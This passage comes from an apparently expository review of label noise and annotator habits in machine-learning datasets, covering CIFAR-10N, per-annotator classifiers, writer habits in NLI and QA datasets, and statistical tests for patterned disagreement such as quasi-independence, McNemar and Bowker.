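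With 10,000 items of which 15% are hard, there are 1,500 coin flips. The standard deviation of the surplus is √1,500, or about 39, and a surplus of two standard deviations, about 77, cannot be ruled out with 95% confidence. Up to 77 of the 8,500 easy items, about 1%, could therefore be on the wrong side of the boundary. Because the surplus grows only with the square root of the number of items N, the share of easy items at risk shrinks as 1/√N. With a million items it is about 0.1%. These are worst-case figures for such a learner when the labels of hard items are coin flips. An adversary who could choose both the labels and the positions of the hard items could put a share of easy items on the wrong side that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

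The guarantee has limited practical value, because minimizing the number of errors is infeasible on large datasets. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov therefore study the voted perceptron, an algorithm then in wide use in language research. A perceptron takes the training items one at a time and moves its boundary whenever it misclassifies one. An item far from the boundary can move it further than one nearby. The voted version keeps all the boundaries from training and classifies new items by a majority vote among them.

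In the worst case for a perceptron, the hard items lie far out on the positive side of the true boundary. About half of them have negative labels, and each of these can push the learned boundary far into the positive side when the perceptron reaches it. The learned boundary moves back only when the perceptron reaches an easy positive item close to the true boundary. The time it spends out of place depends on how often the two kinds of item occur, and neither frequency changes as the dataset grows.

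With 15% hard items, the misleading ones make up 7.5% of the data. A strip of easy positive items next to the true boundary contains another 5%. In a simplified model of the algorithm, the algorithm's boundary leaves this strip with a probability of 7.5% at each step and returns with a probability of 5%. It is therefore beyond the strip 7.5/12.5, or 60%, of the time, and the vote gets every item in the strip wrong. That is 50,000 errors in a million items, or 500 in 10,000, compared with 77 in 10,000 for the learner that counts errors.

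Beigman and Beigman Klebanov prove this only for the simplified model, in which the boundary shifts but never tilts. Their calculation also contains a slip. They use a strip containing 7.5% of the data and say the boundary lies beyond it two-thirds of the time, but their probabilities imply only half the time, which is not a majority. Any narrower strip, such as the one above, restores the conclusion.

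Algorithms in the perceptron family work well when errors are scattered evenly over the items, because the errors push the boundary both ways. Errors cause trouble because of where they fall and because the algorithm gives more weight to mistakes far from the boundary than to those near it. The usual training objective for neural networks also weights mistakes this way, although the theorem does not cover it. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov suggest removing hard items from both the training data and the test data. A second annotator would disagree with the first on about half of the hard items, but the rest would go undetected because the two labels would match.

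### Human errors in CIFAR-10N

Most methods for handling wrong labels assume that labels flip at random, either at a uniform rate or at a rate that depends on the true label. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, attribute this assumption to poor understanding of the real mechanisms. Their model divides an annotator's error into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies and passing circumstances such as fatigue, and only the last resembles a random flip. They found evidence for all three in a dataset where annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another.

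Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, tested the assumption on images. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as truck, deer and ship, and its original labels are almost entirely correct. They paid 747 online workers to label the 50,000 training images again, with three workers per image, and published the results as CIFAR-10N. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong, and taking a majority vote for each image reduced this to 9%.

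Some of the errors depended on the class. Workers confused trucks and automobiles with each other far more often than other pairs, and they chose "automobile" more readily than "truck" and "horse" more readily than "deer". Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether the errors depended only on the class. If they did, an unusual-looking truck would be no more likely to get a wrong label than a typical one.

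They used a neural network trained on the correct labels to sort each class into five groups of similar-looking images. For each group, they calculated how often workers had chosen each of the ten labels. They then made artificial labels with the same confusion rates for each class but no dependence on the image, and measured how far the human rates in each group were from the artificial ones. For comparison, they measured the distance between two sets of artificial rates when only the grouping changed. Over ten repetitions, the human rates were further from the artificial ones than chance would explain (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). When each class was tested separately, all except "automobile" showed a significant difference.

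The p-value probably exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because the ten repetitions reuse the same human labels and so are not independent. But training results point the same way. Wei and colleagues trained the same type of network on human labels and on artificial labels with matching confusion rates, and tested it on correctly labelled images:

| Training labels | Share wrong | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, artificial errors |
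|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | about 0% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| First worker only | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

After a majority vote, 9% of the labels were still wrong, and these errors lowered accuracy by about five points. Artificial errors at the same rate lowered it by less than one point, and at a rate of 40% they lowered it only slightly more than the human errors did at 9%. The vote removed nearly half of the wrong labels but recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy, perhaps because the remaining errors are ones that several people make on the same image. The last row is an artificial extreme, since nobody would build a training set by picking out the wrong labels.

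The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. About 40% of the human labels were wrong, and the network reached 55.5% accuracy with human errors and 56.7% with artificial ones. In the same test for dependence on the image, only about half of the classes showed a significant difference. For the rest, a model in which errors depend only on the class may be good enough. Some of the labels counted as errors in CIFAR-100 are also correct. For example, workers labelled a picture of a man holding a flatfish "man", but the official label is "flatfish".

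### Memorizing wrong labels

The argument that random errors average out assumes that a model has to give one answer for each kind of item. A large neural network can instead memorize individual items, including those with wrong labels. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks can fit an entire training set with randomly assigned labels. Arpit and colleagues then found that networks tend to learn the patterns in correctly labelled items first and fit the wrong labels later. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), many methods for noisy labels rely on this order. They assume that the items the model fits easily are correctly labelled. Stopping training early relies on the same order.

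A network can also memorize wrong answers without losing the rule that they break. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with a random wrong sum. After about 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. From about step 5,000, it began to give the wrong answers from its training data. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them and was still almost perfect on new sums. Du and colleagues could still read the correct digit from an intermediate layer for about half of the mislabelled sums, before later layers replaced it with the memorized one.

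Du and colleagues expect this to break down when more of the labels are wrong, but the network may still contain the rule. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained simple networks on addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock, with random wrong answers for up to 80% of the training items. At 80%, the network answered new problems poorly. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights, it solved new problems almost perfectly. Practitioners could seldom use this method, because it requires knowing what form the solution takes.

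Liu and Lu also found that the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones at the start of training, the reverse of the usual order. They saw the same thing with images of handwritten digits when each step used the whole training set. Du and colleagues saw the usual order. The order evidently depends on how the network is trained, so early stopping is a less certain safeguard than the older work suggested.

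Memorizing wrong labels can still lower test accuracy. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 10% of the labels made wrong. Penalizing memorization made the model fit fewer wrong labels, while its accuracy on correctly labelled training items stayed high. Test accuracy was highest at a penalty that achieved both especially well.

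Memorizing random label errors does not, however, make a model look better on a test. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits with randomly corrupted labels. They measured how much its predictions revealed about the wrong labels beyond what the true class would reveal. On the training images, this measure rose as the network memorized the labels. On new images with freshly drawn random errors, it stayed near zero, because knowing one image's random error doesn't help predict another's. When they gave every training image a wrong label, accuracy on new images fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The predictions still contained information about the true class, much as predictions that are wrong more than half the time do when there are only two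 labels.

When errors depend on the image, a network can learn them as a pattern and repeat them on new images. Wei and colleagues found that their network became confident in the wrong human labels of CIFAR-10N more readily than in artificial wrong labels. They attributed this to people making mistakes on misleading images. A network that learns which trucks people mistake for automobiles may make the same mistake with new trucks. The test images in CIFAR-10 have correct labels, so the mistake lowers the network's test score, unlike the reproduced errors in RVL-CDIP.

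## How models learn the habits of particular annotators

A model can learn the mistakes that many people make on the same item, and it can also learn the habits of a single annotator. One way to detect these habits is to train a separate model on each annotator's labels and test every model on every annotator's data.

### The "yeah" experiment

Reidsma and op den Akker (2008), in *Exploiting ‘Subjective’ Annotations*, used the AMI corpus, 100 hours of recorded meetings, many about designing a television remote control. They looked at utterances that begin with "yeah", which make up about 8% of the dialogue acts in the meetings. Annotators labelled each one as an assessment (such as agreement with an opinion), a backchannel (a sign that the listener is following), a piece of information, or something else.

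Three annotators (DH, S9 and VK) each labelled a share of the meetings, with one meeting in common. On that meeting, alpha was 0.45 between DH and S9 and 0.36 between VK and each of the others. These scores are based on only 111 to 160 utterances per pair, but all are far below the usual cut-offs.

Reidsma and op den Akker divided each annotator's utterances into a training set and a test set. They trained a decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, on each training set and measured its accuracy on all three test sets:

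| Annotator who labelled the training set | Tested on DH's labels | Tested on S9's labels | Tested on VK's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DH | **69%** | 64% | 52% |
| S9 | 59% | **68%** | 48% |
| VK | 63% | 57% | **66%** |

Each row is a classifier and each column is a test set. Scores run from 66% to 69% where the same person labelled the training and test data (in bold), and from 48% to 64% elsewhere. Comparisons within a column are safest, because all three classifiers are tested on the same utterances with the same labels. In every column, the classifier trained on the test annotator's own labels scores highest. On VK's test set, for example, VK's classifier scores 66%, DH's 52% and S9's 48%.

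Random slips could not produce this pattern, and Reidsma and op den Akker conclude that some of the disagreement comes from systematic differences in how the annotators understood the labels. Their method needs only one label per item, so it can use the whole corpus rather than just the small part that several people labelled. They credit an earlier thesis by Rienks for this advantage.

### Other explanations for the table

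The three test sets contain different utterances, and some may be harder than others. That could explain differences along a row but not down a column. Differences down a column could instead come from the size of the training sets. S9's has 1,753 utterances, about half as many as DH's 3,585 or VK's 3,500, which probably makes S9's classifier weaker on every test set. It still beats the other two on S9's own labels. DH's and VK's training sets are almost the same size, yet each classifier scores 6 to 14 points below the other on the other's test set.

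For any two annotators, the advantage of training and testing on the same annotator's labels can be estimated as half the difference between the two classifiers' total accuracy on their own annotators' labels and their total accuracy on each other's. For DH and VK, this gives (69 + 66 − 52 − 63) / 2 = 10 points. A harder test set or a smaller training set lowers one accuracy in each total, so its effect cancels if it lowers both by the same number of points. The advantage is 14.5 points for S9 and VK and 7 points for DH and S9. As expected, it is smallest for DH and S9, the pair with the highest alpha, but three pairs are too few to establish a trend.

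Label frequencies are harder to rule out. VK chose "other" for 26% of the test utterances, compared with 9% for DH and 7% for S9. A classifier that never predicted "other" could score at most 74% on VK's test set, and the classifiers trained on DH's and S9's labels had few examples of that label in their training data. VK may have overused the label, like the annotator in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation. But VK's meetings may have contained more utterances that fitted none of the main categories, in which case the difference would not reflect the annotator's habits.

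DH and S9 make a cleaner comparison, because the four labels occur in similar proportions in their training sets. They still show the 7-point advantage, although the 4-point lead on S9's test set could be partly luck because that set has only 528 utterances. The classifier could also have benefited from familiar speakers and topics if an annotator's training and test utterances came from the same meetings.

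Annotators' habits very probably account for some of the pattern, but nobody can tell from these figures how much. A stronger experiment would have all three annotators label the same large test set, so that only the labels differed between columns.

### Habits in writing examples

Crowd workers often write the examples in a dataset as well as label them, so a model can learn their habits from both the examples and the labels. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three such datasets in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, they wrote multiple-choice questions. A few workers often produced most of the material, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

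Geva and colleagues trained BERT, then a strong language model, with and without a code identifying the writer of each example. They also tested it on writers absent from the training data. They picked five groups of five less productive writers from each dataset, held out one group at a time, and compared BERT's accuracy on that group's examples with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

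| Dataset | Accuracy without writer's code | Accuracy with writer's code | Change in accuracy on new writers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Giving the model a code for the writer improved its results on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p = 0.12). Models don't normally receive such a code, but they may be able to infer the writer from an example's style. When Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, it achieved F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91. On MNLI, its scores were below 0.5.

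Accuracy on new writers fell in all five OpenBookQA groups, though the individual figures are rough because each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions. The results for the other two datasets were mixed.

Geva and colleagues tested whether new writers' questions were simply harder. They held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size constant. If the examples were simply harder, training on a few of them should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for all of the top five writers, so the writers' unfamiliar habits had been lowering the model's accuracy. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, perhaps because that dataset has some 400,000 examples and depends less on a few writers.

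Annotators' habits are mostly habits of writing, and they can mislead a model even if every label is correct. Suppose an annotator always makes the right answer longer than the wrong ones. A model can learn to pick the longest answer, which works on that annotator's questions but fails on other people's.

Someone who only labels existing texts leaves no such trace in them. If texts are assigned at random and the model's input doesn't identify the annotator, the model cannot apply one annotator's rule to that annotator's items and another's rule to the rest. It can only learn the label that annotators most often give to each kind of text. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase and go to different groups of annotators. Most of one group find the phrase offensive and most of the other do not, so the sentences get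 opposite labels. Each annotator may have been consistent, but the model cannot distinguish the result from noise. A model is therefore most likely to learn a labelling habit when many annotators share it, when one person labels most of the data, or when the input identifies the annotator.

### Habits in labelling

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested that last case on texts that the annotators had not written. The researchers combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They trained Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the rating a particular person would give. The model received the text alone, the text with the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text with a code identifying the person.

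When the same people appeared in the training and test data, the personal code improved predictions far more than the demographic details did. Adding the details to the code did not improve them substantially further. When everyone in the test data was new, neither the code nor the details helped noticeably. The model had never seen the new people's codes, so those could not have helped, but a real link between, say, age and politeness ratings should have carried over to new people.

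Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model had been using the demographic details as a substitute for each annotator's personal code. If only one annotator is a multiracial man aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies him. The gains were largest for people whose combination of details was unique, and people with common combinations showed no consistent gain. The model had mostly learned how individuals rate, and very little about groups. However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic details improved predictions and personal codes made them worse.

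Models learn some people's habits better than others'. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms for predicting individual ratings on 46 English datasets. The more an annotator disagreed with the others, the larger the error. On a five-point scale, each standard deviation of extra disagreement added about 0.4 to the mean squared error. The number of labels an annotator contributed made no significant difference. The algorithms may be worse at predicting the ratings of people with unusual opinions, as Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest. The correlation may also partly reflect noise, because careless annotators disagree with the others too, and no algorithm could predict their mistakes.

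### Differences between groups

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, November 2026), a study of sexism in Arabic, compares models with individual annotators. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled all the comments in that dialect as sexist or not, and they split two to one on 34% of the comments.

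The annotators seem to have had stable but different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. The strictest labelled 55% of comments sexist and the most lenient 32%. The widest gap within one dialect was 22 points, among the Moroccan annotators. Carelessness probably doesn't explain these differences, because all nine annotators got at least 95% of the clear-cut check items right, and when they saw a comment again in a later batch, they repeated their earlier label 93% of the time on average.

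Bazaid and Zubiaga compared two smaller Arabic language models, trained on the majority labels, with GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model prompted with the annotators' definition of sexism and a few examples. The models' labels differed from the majority label on 30% to 45% of the contested comments and 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones. On each contested comment, one of the three annotators also disagreed with the majority, so the models did about as well there as an annotator picked at random.

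A model's score can also depend on which annotator supplied the test labels. On the Moroccan test set, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83% to 85% of the time with the two annotators who called more than half of the comments sexist, but only 73% of the time with the one who called 35% sexist. The model flags many comments, so it agrees more with annotators who do the same. It had barely seen the two stricter annotators' labels, so it didn't learn this from them. The models trained on the majority labels agreed about equally with all three annotators, to within three points.

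GPT-5.6 Terra often labelled religious advice about women's dress as sexist, while the annotators mostly did not. The two trained models usually gave these comments the same labels as the annotators, presumably because they had learned from the annotators' labels. It is unclear whether the models learned how Moroccans or Egyptians see such advice or how three particular people see it, because each dialect had its own annotators and Bazaid and Zubiaga did not test the models against labels from new annotators.

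A model that represents disagreement well may still fail to capture differences between groups. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used an irony dataset that records each annotator's gender. A model that predicted the proportion of annotators choosing each label matched both men's and women's judgements better than a model trained on majority labels, but the gap between the two groups stayed the same. The model gives one prediction per text, so it cannot match both groups when men and women read a text differently.

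### A defect or a viewpoint

A learned habit is a defect if each item has one true label, because the model then repeats one person's mistakes. If there is no true label, the habit may accurately reflect how that person sees things. Xu and Jurgens describe some modelling methods that treat disagreement as noise around a hidden true label, and others that treat it as stable behaviour that differs between annotators. Cross-annotator testing cannot show which assumption is right, because accuracy falls in the same way in both cases.

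The answer depends on the task, as it does for the valid disagreements that Baden and colleagues describe. A speaker who begins with "yeah" usually means something by it, but Reidsma and op den Akker think many of these utterances are ambiguous and that annotators who label them differently may both have good reasons.

A single dataset can also contain both kinds of disagreement. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, had annotators identify arguments in tweets that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. They attribute some of the disagreement to inconsistent labelling caused by the difficulty of the task, and some to real differences in what readers infer. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to use annotators' backgrounds to separate the two kinds statistically.

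An annotator's consistency is weak evidence of a viewpoint, because someone who has misread the guidelines will be consistent too. The evidence is stronger if other people with the same background independently make the same choices. Davani and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Waseem in which feminist and anti-racist activists differed systematically from crowd workers in how they labelled hate speech. In contrast, Orlikowski and colleagues found that the habits their model learned did not carry over to new people with the same demographic details. But age, gender, race and education are crude categories, and shared convictions may matter more. It seems reasonable to treat a habit as personal until other people are found to share it.

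A habit that reflects an annotator's viewpoint can still cause problems for a model's users. Reidsma and op den Akker imagine a system that quietly warns people in a meeting when they are being too dominant. There may be no true definition of "too dominant", but if the system has learned one annotator's idea of it, people with a different idea will find many of the warnings wrong. Reidsma and op den Akker call such a classifier a "subjective entity" and advise users to treat its output like another person's opinion.

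One alternative is a classifier that assigns a label only when three models, each trained on a different annotator's labels, agree. When this classifier labelled a "yeah" as "other", it was right 86% of the time, compared with 32% to 59% for the separate models. But it left so many utterances unlabelled that it labelled only 43% of all utterances correctly.

### Splitting the data by annotator

Researchers usually split a dataset into training and test items at random. Each annotator's labels therefore make up about the same share of both sets, so a model that has learned the annotators' habits scores higher on the test because of them.

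Suppose annotators A and B agree on 80% of items and follow opposite rules on the other 20%. A labels a random 70% of the dataset and B labels the rest. A classifier that learns the most common label will follow A's rule on the disputed items. If the dataset is split randomly into training and test sets, the classifier matches all of A's test labels and 80% of B's, so its measured accuracy is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 80% = 94%. If A had labelled the whole dataset, the classifier would score 100%, and nobody would know that there was a second rule. If the team instead trains the classifier only on A's labels and tests it only on B's, it scores 80%, which reveals the disagreement.

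The lower figure may not be the real accuracy. If B's rule is correct, the real accuracy is 80% and the random split overstated it by 14 points. If A's rule is correct, the classifier is perfect and both tests understate its accuracy. If neither rule is objectively correct, 80% is how often someone who labels as B does will agree with the classifier. Splitting by annotator shows how much a score depends on having the same annotators in the training and test data, but the team still has to find out who is right.

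Geva and colleagues recommend keeping the annotators of the test set out of the training set, and checking performance on new annotators while the data is still being collected. To do this, a team has to record who labelled each item and employ enough annotators to reserve some for the test set. It should also have the new annotators label some of the same items as the old ones, because otherwise a drop in accuracy may only mean that the new items are harder. Splitting the data by annotator, like measuring agreement, cannot reveal a mistake that all the annotators make.

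The same problem arises when a company sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) simulated two such companies, using GPT-4o as the annotators for one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the annotators for the other. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained a copy of the same smaller model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then both judged the two trained models on 805 new queries.

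As judges, Claude picked the model trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time and GPT-4o picked it 49.3% of the time. Without an independent measure of quality, it is impossible to tell whether Claude, GPT-4o or both were biased. But the ranking depended on the judge, since on the Elo scale, which chatbot leaderboards use, the model trained on Claude's answers led by 81 points with Claude as the judge and trailed by 7 with GPT-4o. Bansal and Maini recommend that organizations that evaluate models be separate from those that help train them.

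## Testing disagreement for a pattern

Random errors and errors with a pattern can produce the same agreement coefficient, so Reidsma and Carletta proposed a separate test for patterns. It takes only the items that two annotators labelled differently and checks whether their labels are associated, meaning that one annotator's label helps to predict the other's.

### The proposal

Reidsma and Carletta give the example of an annotator who tends to mark rhetorical questions as yes/no questions, while a second annotator labels both kinds correctly. "Do you think I'm made of money?", for instance, has the form of a yes/no question, but the speaker doesn't expect an answer. When the two annotators disagree, the first will often have chosen "yes/no" and the second "rhetorical". If this happens often enough, a test will show an association between their labels. A classifier trained on the first annotator's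 labels could learn to make the same mistake.

An association means that the disagreements contain something a classifier can learn. Reidsma and Carletta warn that finding no association doesn't rule this out, because the doubly labelled sample may be too small for a pattern to show up. They therefore call for further tests.

They don't prescribe a particular test of association, but the usual choice for labels is chi-squared. The researcher makes a table with one annotator's labels as rows and the other's as columns. The expected count in each cell, if the labels were unrelated, is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of items. Chi-squared adds up the squared differences between actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count.

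### Random errors also produce an association

Contrary to the proposal's assumption, disagreements will show an association even when they have no pattern. If one annotator labelled a disagreed item A, the other did not, so the table's diagonal, where the two labels match, is always empty. A test of association will detect this however random the errors are.

With two labels, the association is always perfect. In the example of 100 utterances sorted into statements and requests, the annotators disagreed on 30, and each time a "statement" from one meant a "request" from the other. Chi-squared is 30, a value that unrelated labels would produce less than once in ten million samples. It would be 30 for any other split of the disagreements too, unless the same annotator chose "request" every time. Then neither annotator's label would vary, and there would be no association to calculate.

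The association is weaker with more labels, but it doesn't disappear. Suppose there are K equally common labels and n disagreed items, with errors spread evenly over the wrong labels. Each annotator then uses each label n/K times, so the expected count is n/K² in every cell. The K diagonal cells are empty and together contribute n/K to chi-squared. The other cells hold more items than expected and together contribute n/(K(K − 1)), which brings the total to n/(K − 1).

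The pair of annotators with scattered errors in the earlier A/B/C example disagree on about 240 of their 900 items:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| **B** | 40 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| **C** | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| **Total** | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 |

The expected count in every cell is 80 × 80 / 240 = 26.7. The diagonal contributes 80 to chi-squared and the other cells contribute 40, for a total of 120. For a table of this size, a value above 9.5 is significant at the usual 5% level, so even 19 items with disagreement would be enough for the test to falsely indicate a pattern in purely random errors.

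Measuring the strength of the association instead of its significance doesn't help. Under the same assumptions, Cramér's phi is 1/(K − 1). With the five labels that Reidsma and Carletta used in their simulation, random errors would give a phi of 0.25, as high as the feature's phi in the A/B/C example.

The same thing happens with real data. Penn State's *Advanced Topics I*, part of an online statistics course, lists how the American film critics Gene Siskel and Roger Ebert each rated 160 films as "pro", "con" or "mixed". They disagreed on 59. Chi-squared for those 59 films is 30.1, and unrelated verdicts would produce a value that high in about one in 200,000 samples. But the formula for random errors gives 59/2, or 29.5, so almost all of the 30.1 is due to the empty diagonal.

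### Leaving out the diagonal

One repair is the quasi-independence model, which ignores the diagonal. It gives each row and each column a number, and predicts the count in an off-diagonal cell by multiplying the two. Agresti (1992), in *Modeling Patterns of Agreement and Disagreement*, a survey of statistical models for this kind of table, explains that under this model the two ratings are independent once the annotators disagree, meaning that they are unrelated except that they must differ. The model fits the table of scattered errors perfectly and the film critics' table almost perfectly (chi-squared is below 0.01).

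With K labels, the test has K² − 3K + 1 degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways the data could depart from the model. This is five for four labels and one for three. It is negative for two labels, so the test cannot be used with only two.

With three labels, the test can detect only disagreements that tend to run in a circle. It multiplies the number of items that the first annotator labelled A and the second labelled B by the number labelled B and C and the number labelled C and A. It then compares this product with the one for the reversed pairs (B and A, C and B, A and C). Any table in which each disagreement is equally common in both directions will pass.

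The disagreement over rhetorical questions can still fail this test if there are other disagreements to compare it with. Suppose the labels are "rhetorical", "yes/no" and "other", and random errors put 40 items in each of the six off-diagonal cells. If the first annotator also marks 60 rhetorical questions as yes/no questions, that cell rises to 100 and the model no longer fits (p = 0.01).

However, quasi-independence cannot detect label overuse, the pattern Reidsma and Carletta used to show the danger. If one annotator overuses C equally on A and B items, both off-diagonal counts in that annotator's C row rise by the same factor, so the model fits as well as before with a larger number for that row. It can also fit when both annotators overuse C. In the A/B/C example, two such annotators disagree on 225 items, with about 56 in each of the four cells that pair C with another label and none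 in the two cells that pair A with B. The model can come arbitrarily close to this table by using very small numbers for some labels and very large ones for others.

The quasi-independence model can also fit poorly just because the categories are ordered. Agresti analyses 118 tissue slides that two pathologists graded in four categories, from negative to invasive cancer. Quasi-independence fits much better than ordinary independence, but still poorly (p = 0.02). When the pathologists disagreed, a high grade from one tended to go with a relatively high grade from the other. Agresti expects this of nearly any ordered scale. Even if each pathologist's judgement varied at random, they would confuse neighbouring grades more often than distant ones.

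### Comparing with simulated random errors

A researcher can also keep chi-squared but compare it with values from simulated random errors. For the two annotators who overuse C, the researcher would give each of 225 simulated items a random pair of different labels, calculate chi-squared, and repeat this a few thousand times. The simulated values would mostly lie within five points of 115. The annotators' actual chi-squared is 225, so their disagreements clearly have a pattern.

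The comparison is less reliable when only one annotator overuses a label. Suppose the six off-diagonal cells hold 40 items each, and one annotator's overuse of C raises two of them to 80. Chi-squared is then 160, the same value the formula gives for 320 random disagreements. It is safer to simulate the count in each cell as well, because an obvious imbalance can fail to show up in a single summary statistic.

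The result also depends on which errors the simulation treats as random. If some true labels are more common than others, evenly spread errors will fill the cells unevenly, so the simulation has to use the true label frequencies or a good estimate of them.

A simulation can also be too realistic to use in a test for patterns. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a paper on agreement in image labelling, rejects the assumption that errors are uniform and fits its simulated errors to disagreements between real annotators. This suits the paper's aim of checking whether agreement measures work. But if the simulated errors in a test for patterns copied the annotators' habits, the real disagreements would resemble the simulated ones, and the test could miss those habits.

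### Comparing how often annotators use each label

Instead of repairing the association test, one can ask whether two annotators use the labels equally often. Statisticians call this marginal homogeneity, because the totals stand in the margins of the table. With two labels, the standard method is McNemar's test. It compares the number of disagreements in one direction, b, with the number in the other, c:

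chi-squared = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The annotators disagreed on 30 of the 100 utterances, 20 in one direction and 10 in the other, so the test statistic is (20 − 10)²/30, or 3.3 (p = 0.07). If all 30 disagreements had been in the same direction, the statistic would have been 30. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.344 in both cases.

Wiebe, Bruce and O'Hara, in *Development and Use of a Gold-Standard Data Set for Subjectivity Classifications*, had four people label 504 sentences and clauses from the *Wall Street Journal* as subjective or objective. Two of them disagreed on 110. In 91 of these cases the first chose "objective" and the second "subjective", and in the other 19 the labels were reversed. McNemar's test gives a chi-squared statistic of 47, far more than chance would explain. The pair's kappa of 0.57 indicates mediocre agreement but doesn't reveal this pattern.

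Wiebe and colleagues used the imbalance to improve the guidelines. They estimated a bias-corrected label for each sentence from the four annotators' labels, then showed the annotators where their own labels differed from it. Three annotators discussed the differences, and the team then rewrote the guidelines. On new text, kappa between these three rose from 0.57–0.63 to 0.65–0.76. The fourth, who had missed the discussion, barely improved. However, the three still used the labels at significantly different rates, so the bias remained.

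With three or more labels, the Stuart–Maxwell test compares the two annotators' totals for every label at once. Bowker's test is stricter and checks for symmetry, where each kind of disagreement is equally common in both directions. It applies McNemar's formula to every pair of labels and adds up the results. As Penn State explains, a symmetric table always has equal totals, but equal totals don't guarantee symmetry. For example, one annotator might say A where the other says B, B where the other says C, and C where the other says A. If these three disagreements are equally common, each label's total is the same for both annotators, so they pass Stuart–Maxwell but fail Bowker's test.

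Bowker's test is also much more sensitive to the rhetorical questions than quasi-independence is. With 100 items in one cell and 40 in each of the others, it gives a chi-squared of 25.7. Chance would produce a value that high in about one in 100,000 samples. The film critics' disagreements are almost perfectly symmetric, with a chi-squared of 0.6, compared with an average of 3 from random variation alone.

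A related model, quasi-symmetry, lets annotators differ in how often they use each label but requires the rest of the association to be the same in both directions. A good fit is expected with or without a harmful pattern, because scattered random errors are symmetric too and fit the model just as well. Agresti describes an argument that any reasonable model of agreement should be quasi-symmetric, provided that annotators work independently and differ from each other in the same way on every item. Wiebe and colleagues therefore went too far when they took the model's very good fit to their data as strong evidence of a symmetric pattern in the disagreement.

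Agresti concludes that the two pathologists disagreed mainly because they used the categories at different rates, and less because they could not tell the categories apart. A simple model of their grades fitted well, but it fitted very badly when constrained so that both pathologists used each category at the same rate. The most marked disagreements were on slides that one pathologist put in the third category and the other put in the second or fourth.

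These tests detect only differences between annotators. The two who overuse C each label 225 items A, 225 items B and 450 items C. Their totals are identical and their disagreements are symmetric, so the Stuart–Maxwell test and Bowker's test would detect no difference between them. Agresti warns that two annotators can have identical totals that both differ from the truth.

### Agreement on each label

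To find a habit that both annotators share, one can calculate kappa separately for each label. This amounts to merging all the other labels into one and asking how well the annotators agree on, for example, "C" against "not C". When both annotators use a label for the same share p of the items and agree on it for a share a, Agresti's formula for the label's kappa is

(a − p²) / (p(1 − p))

For the annotators with scattered errors, p is 1/3 and a is 0.245 for every label, so each label has a kappa of 0.60, the same as the overall score. For those who overuse C, the figures differ:

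| Label | Share of items given this label by each annotator | Share on which both chose it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 18.75% | 0.67 |
| B | 25% | 18.75% | 0.67 |
| C | 50% | 37.5% | 0.50 |

C has the lowest kappa, even though both annotators label every true C item correctly, because a third of the items each of them marks as C are really A or B. The overall kappa of 0.60 is a weighted average of the three figures, so it does not show how they differ.

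The pairs of labels that annotators confuse give an even clearer sign:

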